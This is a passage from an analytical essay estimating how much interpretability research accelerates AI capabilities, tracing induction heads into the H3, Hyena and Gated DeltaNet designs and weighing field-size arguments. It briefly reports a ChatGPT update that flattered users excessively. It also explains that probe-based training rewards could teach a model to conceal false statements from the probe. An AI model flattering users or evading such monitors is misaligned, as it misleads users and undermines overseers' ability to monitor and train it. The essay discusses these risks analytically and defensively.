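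A stricter method looks for pairs of papers with nearly identical influence on later work. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports many such pairs among Nobel Prize-winning papers. It classes 64 of 80 annotated papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those, the same people had spread one result over several publications. The other 34 acknowledged an independent counterpart.

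Estimating how often people make the same discovery independently requires counting the discoveries made only once as well. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that attempt this, and the rates are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in a shared database before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first imply a rate of about 0.02 per cent.

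Clancy turns these rates into waiting times. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is h each year, then

P(nobody has made it after n years) = (1 − h)ⁿ

When h, the yearly chance that someone makes a missed discovery, is 2 to 3 per cent, the discovery has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of still being missing after 20 years. But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If h is 10 per cent for an important idea, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years drops to 12 per cent.

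The same formula gives a rough discount for small efficiency gains. A gain worth t today has an expected value of t(1 − h)ⁿ for a capability level the field reaches n years later. For a gain of 6.6 days and a level five years away, the expected value is 5.8 days if h is 2.5 per cent and about five hours if h is 50 per cent.

Nobody has measured h for AI. It is probably high for ways to make language models cheaper to train, because their value is obvious and many well-funded teams are looking for them. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of going undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, and some interpretability findings are like this. Few of the people who first studied induction heads could have known which architectures the work would inspire. Still, how much such a finding speeds up AI depends on when someone would have found an equally good architecture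 by any route, and that may be much sooner than anyone else would have described the same circuit.

Multiple discoveries of the same result may also make science look more redundant than it is. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) points out that half-formed ideas travel as gossip and casual remarks, so two people who "independently" make a discovery may have picked up the same hint. Without one of them, the other might not have made the discovery. Clancy's examples of scientific communities that were cut off from each other support this. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, for example, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

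### Publication and who already has the knowledge

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) study whether to publish AI research that people could misuse. They ask whether would-be attackers would acquire the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from one another. They call this "counterfactual possession". Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

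This argument concerns deliberate misuse, but it also applies to capability externalities. A leading AI company with its own interpretability team may already have an insight that an outside group is about to publish, while a small company without the engineers or chips to use it gains little. Competent developers somewhat behind the leaders probably benefit most. Publication may therefore help them catch up without making the most advanced systems arrive much sooner.

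Shevlane and Dafoe also apply counterfactual possession to defenders. They think a large technology company such as Facebook, when it is the defender, may be the party most likely to discover the insight without help, in which case publication adds little to the defence. Anyone who justifies a risky paper by arguing that attackers would have found the insight anyway also has to ask whether the defenders would have.

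However, they reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If five groups have the same result and each publishes because the other four will, the marginal effect of each paper is close to zero, but together the groups have made the result public.

This objection is sound as a guide to conduct, and it also matters for estimates. The discount for one paper should account for everyone else who might have had the idea, including other interpretability researchers. The discount for interpretability as a whole should count only people outside the field, because the comparison is with a world where the field doesn't exist. Adding up the small marginal effects of individual papers would therefore understate both the field's benefits and its harms.

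### What mainstream researchers work out by default

If other people would have found the capability insights anyway, but not the safety insights, discounting for this makes interpretability research look better. Byrnes made an argument of this kind in 2019, in an online discussion with Chris Olah. He thought that understanding a particular trained model, with its weights and activations, was very useful for safety, while understanding why a choice of architecture, learning algorithm or training settings works well helped capabilities a lot and safety only a little.

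He expected that mainstream researchers would need no encouragement to learn why designs work. He predicted that people who understood their designs would outcompete the researchers who were then using neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs automatically. He did not expect anyone to work out what trained models had learned unless people like Olah kept pushing for it.

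Olah replied that many people expect understanding trained models to lead to better designs. A typical machine learning experiment gives the researcher one or two bits of feedback about whether the model did better or worse than a baseline. Understanding the resulting model could give far more feedback. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, so a developer who wanted the model to understand curvature better might add neurons there.

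But Olah doubted this was much of an advantage in practice. While his team was working out that extra neurons might help in one particular place, somebody else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. If trial and error is that effective, the field would soon have made most of the same gains without interpretability, and Byrnes's asymmetry still holds even though one kind of understanding contributes to the other.

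The asymmetry is weaker for ideas that researchers would take a long time to reach by trial and error. The online post *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* separates improvements within the current paradigm, such as better training settings, from discoveries that lead to a new one. Its author doubts that interpretability helps much with small improvements, because researchers can test those faster than current tools can explain them, but is less sure about new paradigms. The author imagines interpretability producing a result that improves models, after which other researchers quickly take up the work and find many more.

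Even then, the author warns, the counterfactual is hard to judge, and the true acceleration may be smaller than it looks. One reason is that the newcomers would otherwise have done other capability research, so the acceleration is only how much more they find with interpretability than they would have found without it.

Another of Olah's findings is evidence against Byrnes's view. Olah had asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted concrete steps for improving their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could provide those steps, which is also when it would help capabilities. But if mainstream researchers take up interpretability for their own reasons, they will also produce some of its safety benefits by default.

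### Whether companies would have built interpretability anyway

The discount therefore applies to safety as well as capabilities. Let c be the share of the safety gain that would not have happened without the safety community's work, and d the same share of the acceleration. The net effect becomes

c·S − X·d·A

Discounting leaves the sign of the net effect unchanged if c and d are equal, but can flip it either way if they differ. A project with S = 2, A = 1 and X = 3 has a net effect of −1 before any discount. If Byrnes is right, c might be 0.8 and d only 0.2, which raises the net effect to +1. A project with S = 4 and the same A and X has an undiscounted effect of +1. If companies would have built most of the safety tools themselves, so that c is 0.4 and d is 0.8, the effect falls to −0.8. Discounting only the capability cost means assuming, rather than showing, that others would not have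 produced the safety benefit anyway.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dylan Matthews (2026) admitted that he had been wrong in 2015 to dismiss concern about AI, and credited Olah with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability. A commenter replied that AI companies would probably have done this research even without the safety movement, because customers do not want a black box. He also doubted that interpretability had achieved much.

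The first reply said that interpretability tools had been shown to identify misalignment. That is evidence that the tools work, but not that anyone in the safety community made them arrive sooner. After another participant pointed this out, the person who had replied first roughly compared AI companies' citations for recent interpretability papers with their safety ratings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked above OpenAI, and all three ranked far above the rest.

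If customer demand were enough to produce interpretability research, we would expect the other companies to do more of it, since their customers presumably dislike black boxes too. So the comparison is some evidence that safety-minded people made a difference, but it is weak. It covers only a handful of companies, and the person who made it called it a crude search whose criteria others could dispute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also large research organisations that might lead in many subjects. A company's interpretability papers may also have helped it earn a good safety rating.

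Another participant accepted that some of the safety community's achievements would have happened anyway, but thought it was still worthwhile to get them earlier. That is the right standard, so the sceptic's point reduces the credit but doesn't eliminate it. If Olah and others brought the field forward by five years, the community deserves credit for the safety benefits of those five years and blame for any acceleration of AI they caused. No one in the discussion tried to estimate the number of years.

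The answer probably differs by type of work. Companies have a commercial reason to build cheap misuse monitors and tools for tracing unwanted behaviour to training data, so the safety community may have sped these up only slightly. Customers who want to know why a product gave a wrong answer are less likely to pay for research into whether a model is deceiving its developer. Without people who were worried about deception, research on it would therefore more likely have come much later.

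## Insights traced from interpretability into model design

In the best-known case of interpretability influencing model design, researchers, mostly at Stanford, used work on induction heads to design H3, a partial replacement for the transformer's attention mechanism. They then generalised H3 into Hyena. Because they documented what they had borrowed and published results for rival designs, readers can make a better guess than in most cases at what would have happened without the interpretability work.

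### Induction heads

An attention head works with three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and collects their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each token a record of the token before it. In "Marie Curie", for example, "Curie" carries a record of "Marie". When "Marie" comes up again, the induction head attends to "Curie" because its record matches.

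Olsson, Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the last time the current token appeared, and raises that token's probability. Because the sequences are random, the model cannot be relying on phrases memorised in training.

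The Anthropic team suspected that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with more than one layer, the drop grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, then stayed there. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never improved much at in-context learning.

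The models' new mistakes fitted this explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursley" but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the transformer so that each key mixes in the key of the token before it:

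k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Training sets the mixing weight σ(α), which lies between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", a single layer can form an induction head, and one-layer models did develop in-context learning. In another experiment, removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the team had only correlational evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning.

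Later evidence supports a causal role for induction heads in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing every induction head from models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced accuracy on an artificial prediction task to chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so these heads may not fully explain performance on the task.

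### From toy tasks to H3

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length. A state-space model instead carries a summary of fixed size, the state, from one token to the next:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here u is the input, x the state and y the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices of parameters. By 2022 these models did well on audio but trailed transformers on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why, using two toy tasks inspired by the work on induction heads. In the induction task, the model has to repeat whatever followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by a second "a", and has to output "2".

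Existing state-space models did badly on both. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ diag(shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, ⊙ multiplies them element by element, and "shift" and "diag" are two small state-space models. In the example, one part of the layer can specialise in the key "a". The shift model moves each key along by one place, as the earlier head in an induction circuit does, so the preceding "a" is available when the model processes "2". Multiplying by V lets "2" through and blocks values that followed other letters. The diag model stores the "2", and multiplying by Q outputs it when "a" comes up again.

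To see whether this helped with real language, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on the same web text. They reported perplexity, which measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They also tried hybrids that kept ordinary attention in two of the twelve layers.

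| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity of hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Used alone, H3 beat its closest rival, Gated State Spaces, by 3 points and nearly matched attention, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was right. But the hybrids are a better guide to later practice, and among them H3 led the same rival by only 0.2 points. The Gated State Spaces hybrid already beat the transformer by 0.8 points, so about four-fifths of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer was available without a layer designed for recall. This is probably because two attention layers can do the recall for the whole model.

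The toy tasks were also an imperfect guide to performance on real language. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but better on real text. Fu and colleagues trained a pure H3 model for longer, and it averaged 40.4 per cent on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The hybrid averaged 53.9 per cent, and GPT-Neo, a transformer of similar size, averaged 50.8 per cent.

Fu and colleagues wrote that research on the mechanisms of transformers had informed H3's design and their choice of tasks. They also built on earlier state-space models and took the multiplications from linear attention, a variant of attention from 2020 that needs less compute. The paper's other main contribution, FlashConv, is a fast way of running state-space layers on modern chips that comes from signal processing and hardware engineering. They considered it critical for reaching billions of parameters.

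### What Hyena took over

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, turned H3's pattern into a general recipe. Starting from the values, z¹ = v, a Hyena layer repeats one step:

zⁿ⁺¹ = xⁿ ⊙ (hⁿ ∗ zⁿ)

Each xⁿ is a projection of the input, like a query or a key, and ∗ is a convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted sum of itself and earlier entries. The filter hⁿ holds the weights and can be as long as the text. The recipe gives Gated State Spaces with one step, and H3 with two steps and a particular kind of filter. So someone unaware of induction heads could have come close to H3 by repeating the step in Gated State Spaces.

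Poli and colleagues also used the toy tasks for Hyena. They added others, such as counting and arithmetic, and made recall much harder with longer sequences and more symbols. At 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena model answered 97.2 per cent of recall questions correctly, compared with 0.6 per cent for H3. H3's near-perfect score on sequences of 20 tokens had shown very little about how it would handle long texts. The ranking of designs on the harder tasks matched their ranking on a large collection of real text, so researchers can use tests like these to reject a bad design before a full training run.

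On that real text, a Hyena model of 355 million parameters roughly matched a transformer of the same size with about 20 per cent less training computation. It was twice as fast as highly optimised attention at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but it had no speed advantage on short texts.

The strongest statement of credit comes from *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), in which Stanford's Hazy Research group announced the Hyena design. It lists three lines of work without which Hyena would have been impossible: advances in long-sequence models, including H3; new ways to represent long convolutions; and "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers." An online post about the episode, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, quotes this sentence but replaces the first two items with an ellipsis, which makes interpretability look like the only essential contribution.

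### Where the line stands in 2026

The same post predicted that this type of architecture would probably not become the state of the art. A commenter added that, as far as they knew, no capability advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Both views were reasonable at the time, but the hybrids have since done much better than either view suggested.

The clearest example is Qwen3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* describes the first of them, a model with 397 billion parameters, as a hybrid that uses linear attention. According to SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, 45 of its 60 layers use Gated DeltaNet and the other 15 use a form of full attention. Alibaba's earlier attempt, Qwen3-Next, had done worse than a smaller conventional model, though it was trained on less than half as much data. Marie (2026),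 in *Qwen3.5*, concludes that the new release settles whether such models keep improving with size, and that they can be state of the art.

Other developers build hybrids too. Together AI, a cloud computing company that worked with the Stanford group, made StripedHyena by combining parts of Hyena and the transformer. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small hybrids that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with their training code on 30 November 2026. The companies with the strongest closed models do not publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use any of these designs.

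So the commenter's claim now depends on whether Gated DeltaNet owes anything to interpretability. The layer's memory is a matrix S. Ordinary linear attention writes to the memory by adding the product of each value and key, and reads from it with a query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜqₜ

If a text pairs "a" with 2 and later with 7, this memory returns a blend of the two. Gated DeltaNet uses a different rule, which *OSDN* (2026) sets beside a dozen related ones:

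Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The term in brackets erases what the memory holds under the current key before the new value goes in. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, a query equal to the key returns exactly the new value, 7. The factor α makes the memory's older contents fade.

None of this required research on induction heads. *FG²-GDN* (2026), a paper on a later variant, traces the memory to work on "fast weights" from 1992 and to linear attention from 2020, and the erasing rule to a 2021 paper. All of that work came before Olsson and colleagues published their paper on induction heads in March 2022.

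Another part of Gated DeltaNet layers does resemble the interpretability work. Before a key reaches the memory, a short convolution mixes it with the keys of the few tokens before it. The smeared key is the simplest case, with two tokens and weights that add up to 1. H3 applied its shift to the keys, Hyena applied a short convolution to all its projections, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), an update to the layer, applies one to queries, keys and values. *Muir* (November 2026), on another linear-attention design, calls such local mixing standard practice and critical for recall from the prompt.

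Even in this case, researchers also found short convolutions without interpretability research. In 2021, before Anthropic had published anything on induction heads, David So and colleagues at Google ran an automated search for better transformers. The resulting design, Primer, applies short convolutions to the queries, keys and values. The search found them by trial and error, with no theory of what they were for.

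### Was the interpretability work needed?

The toy tasks are older than the interpretability work too. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, used associative recall to test a network with an external memory. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, came closer still to the later designs. Their memory followed the rule

A(t) = λA(t−1) + ηh(t)h(t)ᵀ

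where h is the network's current activity, λ makes old memories fade and η sets how strongly new ones register. Apart from the erasing step, this is much like the memory in a modern linear-attention layer, although it uses the same activity as both key and value. They tested it on strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", to which the right answer is 9. With 20 recurrent units, their network made errors on 1.8 per cent of the strings, and a standard LSTM of the same size on 60.8 per cent. Fu and colleagues cite this paper as their source for associative recall.

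A 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues already contained both the recall test and a close relative of the later mechanism, but it presented recall as a toy task that suited their method very well. Olsson and colleagues later gave reason to think that the same skill accounts for much of what makes transformers good at language. Designers then had grounds to concentrate on recall, and to expect that a layer that solved the toy task would also predict real text better.

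I expect the Stanford group would have found this weakness eventually, because the gap between state-space models and transformers was obvious and recall was a familiar test.

The finding therefore helped H3 and Hyena, but probably wasn't needed. It mattered even less for the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5. Their memory comes from a separate line of work, and interpretability may at most have made short convolutions common somewhat sooner.

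A comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* explains why a credited insight can still make little difference. If there are already many ways to reach a goal, another may not help at all, whereas the first workable approach to a hard problem can be very valuable. Making attention more efficient seems to be one of the easier goals, since researchers have done it in several ways.

Suppose, for a rough estimate, that Hyena's 20 per cent saving had held for the largest models and that every leading developer had adopted it. Matching the old result with 0.8 of the computation is a 1.25-fold efficiency gain, equal to about 74 days of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 30 days if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. If interpretability deserves a fifth of the credit, as the comparison of hybrids loosely suggests, its share is 6 to 15 days. Allowing for the chance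 that others would have found the same ideas later would reduce this further. The calculation omits savings in text generation, which were the main reason for using Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next and could matter more than the saving in training.

### Attention sinks

Efficiency researchers also find internal phenomena for themselves. Attention sinks are the best example. An attention head turns its match scores s into weights with the softmax function:

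aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads learn to put it on the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens mean.

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described this in 2023 while trying to make language models run on very long streams of text. To save memory, a system can keep only the most recent tokens, but models broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out. This is because, under the formula, if a head puts 90 per cent of its weight on the first token, removing that token makes every other weight ten times as large. The head then passes on much more of the information that had previously had little effect. Xiao and colleagues solved the problem by permanently keeping the first few tokens alongside the recent ones.

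This fix depended on observing the model's attention. Somebody might have found it by trying different tokens to keep, but there was little reason to try the first ones without seeing where the attention went. People working on efficiency had their own reason to look, so the fix did not require the interpretability field.

Gated attention, a later method, addresses the same behaviour by changing the architecture. The layer multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. When a head has no useful output for that token, its gate can be close to 0, which removes the need for a sink. SemiAnalysis lists gated attention in the 15 full-attention layers of Qwen3.5, so the idea is now used in a large production model.

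This time the design came first, through trial and error. Zihan Qiu and colleagues on the Qwen team compared many positions and forms for the gate, picked the one that gave the best results, and used attention sinks to help explain why it worked. Knowing about sinks made the result easier to understand and trust.

Whether any of this counts as interpretability depends on the definition. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts it even when the analysis is informal. He argues that sustained study of attention, including sinks, has led to many fundamental improvements, and he similarly credits interpretability with better ways of representing each token's position in a transformer. If the definition covers all research into a network's internal workings, he is right, and interpretability has contributed a good deal to capabilities. But the people who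 did this work were mostly trying to build better models. They would have done it even if nobody had taken up interpretability for safety, so it is weak evidence about the effect of safety-minded researchers joining the field.

### Using a model's internals to train it

Potts also lists cases in which interpretability methods improved a model more directly. The oldest is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to visualise what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a state-of-the-art design for ImageNet. This is a counterexample to the claim that interpretability has never made a leading model more accurate. The visualisations helped but were hardly needed, since other researchers could have tried the same changes to the network and measured the accuracy.

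Goodfire wants to make this a routine part of training. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by its chief executive, Eric Ho, proposes that developers watch how a model's internal representations form during training, trace faults to their causes and edit them. Ho expects the same tools to make training and distillation (teaching a smaller model to copy a larger one) more efficient, which would be a capability gain. The essay gives no measurements of models trained this way.

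Ho's main example is a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, and Ho thinks better tools could have turned that impression into a specific finding in time. Potts draws a less favourable lesson from the same episode. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes by ordinary analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, all without examining circuits or activations.

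The episode is a baseline for Goodfire's later work with Ai2 on tracing unwanted behaviour to training examples. Developers can already find and fix such faults without interpretability, so tracing helps to the extent that it finds them sooner or removes them with less damage to the rest of the model. To measure that, researchers would have to give two teams the same faulty model and the same budget, and let only one use interpretability tools.

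Feature-based rewards go further, because they make a reading of the model's internals part of the training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Goodfire has used this approach against hallucination, the confident assertion of false statements. In a simple version, the reward is

R = T − λp

where T is the usual reward for a good answer, p is a probe's estimate that the answer contains a false statement, and λ sets the penalty. The obvious alternative is to have another language model check each answer and supply p. A comparison with the untrained model shows only that the reward works. A comparison with the language-model judge, at equal cost, would show what interpretability adds.

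The method is helpful because probes take little compute, so a reward based on them can cover far more answers than one that takes more compute. It would be needed only if the model's activations revealed errors that no judge practical to run could find in the text.

The method also poses a safety risk, because training rewards any change that lowers p. A model can lower p by making fewer false statements or by representing them in a way that the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, developers can no longer rely on the probe for either monitoring or training. They can guard against this by keeping some probes out of training and checking whether their results still match independent tests of the answers.

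## The argument that interpretability is too small a field to matter

The history of H3 and Hyena gives an estimate for one line of work. Another approach is to estimate interpretability's share of all AI research. If that share is tiny, the field may hardly change the speed of AI, whatever a few of its papers inspired. Paul Christiano made this argument, with figures, about safety research in general in his exchange with Hendrycks.

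### Christiano's figures

Christiano suggested that if one researcher in ten works on safety, and none of them worries about advancing capabilities as a side effect, they should speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. He reasoned that even 10 per cent more people working directly on capabilities would probably speed up progress by only about 3 per cent, and that safety researchers would add less because they are not trying to speed anything up. He offered this as a rough argument and told people to look at the facts in any given case.

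The 3 per cent implies an elasticity, which is the percentage change in output that follows from a 1 per cent change in an input. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to L^ε, where L is the number of capability researchers. Then

1.10^ε = 1.03

ε = ln 1.03 / ln 1.10 ≈ 0.31

At this elasticity, a newcomer adds about 31 per cent as much as the average researcher already there, and doubling the whole workforce makes progress only 24 per cent faster. Christiano attributed such low returns to many researchers pursuing the same promising ideas and to their dependence on computing power, which does not automatically grow when a company hires more people.

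Safety researchers need one more term, r, for how useful their work is to capabilities compared with direct work. Christiano's two figures put r below about a third. If a field's workforce is a fraction s of the capability workforce, then

extra speed ≈ ε·s·r

Suppose interpretability researchers make up 1 per cent of the workforce and their work is a tenth as useful for capabilities as direct work. Interpretability would then speed up progress by 0.31 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.03 per cent, so ten years of progress would arrive roughly one day early.

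### How large the field is

The 1 per cent in this example is an assumption. Real figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, depending on who counts as an interpretability researcher and who counts as an AI researcher.

Publications are the easiest measure of a field's size to count consistently. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026. It used a language model to classify the papers by topic from their titles and abstracts. Safety papers made up 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019, 6.1 per cent in 2025 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. Interpretability was the largest branch of safety, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers over the whole period. The analysis gives no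 yearly count for interpretability, but if its share of safety papers stayed at 28 per cent, it made up about 1.7 per cent of all accepted papers in 2025 and 2.4 per cent in 2026.

Narrower definitions give lower numbers. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase, and projects that there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports only 23 publications from 2024 in a search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Conference counts also leave out workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

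Counts of people are patchier. A September 2025 tally of technical AI safety organisations lists about 620 full-time staff, including 122 at organisations it classes under interpretability. It puts each organisation in a single class, so all 40 of the safety staff it lists for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and none of Google DeepMind's do. It also misses people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, and a researcher at one listed university centre said the centre's true number was nearly double the one listed. Still, Olson (2026) gave a similar order of magnitude in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writing that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

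The size of the rest of the workforce is even less certain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. That includes people who fine-tune and deploy existing models, most of whom have little influence on how fast the leading models improve. Under a strict definition, the number is much smaller. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, searched 3 million consultants and found technically competent machine learning researchers only in the low thousands. The total staff of the leading AI companies is also a poor substitute, because many employees do no research. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles made up 31 per cent of Anthropic's job openings and 28 per cent of OpenAI's.

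The table repeats the sum with these figures, keeping the elasticity at 0.31 and r at a tenth.

| Measure of interpretability's size | Share | Extra speed | Time saved over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 staff against 519,000 US AI developers | 0.024% | 0.0007% | 38 minutes |
| 100 mechanistic papers against the three conferences' 2025 total | 0.8% | 0.025% | 22 hours |
| Estimated share of conference papers, 2025 | 1.7% | 0.05% | 1.9 days |
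| Estimated share of conference papers, 2026 | 2.4% | 0.07% | 2.7 days |

The top row is almost certainly too low. If, say, 5,000 people do the research that determines how fast the leading models improve, 122 interpretability researchers equal 2.4 per cent of that number, as in the bottom row. A few days is therefore a reasonable estimate if the other two assumptions hold.

An error in r could change the estimate more than an error in the elasticity. The elasticity is one person's guess from soon after the release of ChatGPT, but even an elasticity of 1, meaning no crowding and no shortage of chips, would raise the bottom row only to about nine days. If interpretability were as useful for capabilities as direct work (r = 1), the bottom row would rise to 27 days, and the arithmetic allows r to be larger than 1.

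### One large finding

The largest estimate for Hyena is that interpretability would have been responsible for 6 to 15 days of speedup if every leading developer had adopted the design and its savings had held at the largest scale. Neither happened, but this is several times the 2.7 days calculated for the whole field over ten years, so one successful paper could have made that calculation badly wrong.

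Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan raised this problem in their post on publishing interpretability work. They think the effects of research findings are heavy-tailed: a few findings have most of the impact, and the typical one has almost none. Their example is the transformer, which Anson Ho's study estimated was equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that publishing five minor results without harm is no evidence that a major result would be harmless too.

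Heavy tails do not by themselves make the average wrong. If breakthroughs fall on researchers at random, a field with 1 per cent of the researchers gets 1 per cent of the breakthroughs, and the sum still gives the right expected value. The difficulty is in estimating r from the field's record. Suppose one interpretability paper in a thousand brings a large capability gain and the others bring none. The chance that 657 papers include no such gain is

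0.999^657 ≈ 52%

Anyone looking at that record would then have an even chance of concluding that interpretability does nothing for capabilities, even though its true average effect on them might be large.

The possible size of a breakthrough matters too. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that understanding superposition might lead to transformers that need a tenth of the computing power. Such a gain would speed up AI by 10 to 12 months if nobody else would have found an equivalent in that time. A 1 per cent chance of it gives an expected speed-up of about three days, as much as everything in the table's bottom row, and a 10 per cent chance gives a month.

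One researcher Hobbhahn and Chan consulted gave a reason to expect r to rise as the field improves. He thought detecting deception would take far more understanding than anyone has, perhaps enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, with no numerical optimisation. He saw little sign that current architectures, which developers found mostly by guesswork, are close to the best that the hardware and data allow. So he expected understanding at that level to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. If he is right, an estimate of r from a period when the tools were weak will be too low once the tools work.

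### Whether safety researchers have unusual ideas

James Payor, who also took part in the exchange with Christiano, argued that headcount is a poor guide to a field's influence because some of the most valuable ideas come from people concerned about AI safety. He thought these people were unusually able to picture artificial general intelligence and inclined to look for designs more interesting than "stack more layers", the slogan for making networks bigger. His main example was Christiano's early work on learning from human feedback. He expected mechanistic interpretability to become another example by helping other researchers invent better architectures, and he linked to the H3 paper.

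Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many such ideas but thought they were mostly irrelevant to progress. He said capability researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, and that the field has persistently overrated them compared with spending money on larger models. In his view, safety-minded people who sped up AI did so almost entirely by correcting this mistake early, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He did not count this as a side effect of safety research, because it was a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities. He said human feedback also involved little cleverness, because it meant scaling a model and optimising it for what people want.

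The growth rates in Epoch AI's data partly support Christiano. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute accounts for ln 5 / ln 15, or 59 per cent, of the growth in effective compute. The remaining 41 per cent is a substantial share that could come from ideas, although much of it may come from engineering and better data.

Training on human feedback is a harder example for Christiano to dismiss. Whether or not the idea was clever, a few safety-minded researchers did much to develop a method that helped produce ChatGPT, and a calculation from headcount could not have predicted that. But the method's success does not show how long the industry would have taken to adopt something similar without them.

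Citation counts support the same conclusion, but more weakly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that the average safety article had been cited 33 times, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. If citations measured influence on capabilities, this would double r, but the estimate would still be only a few days. Average citation counts cannot test Payor's case, which depends on rare ideas with very large effects.

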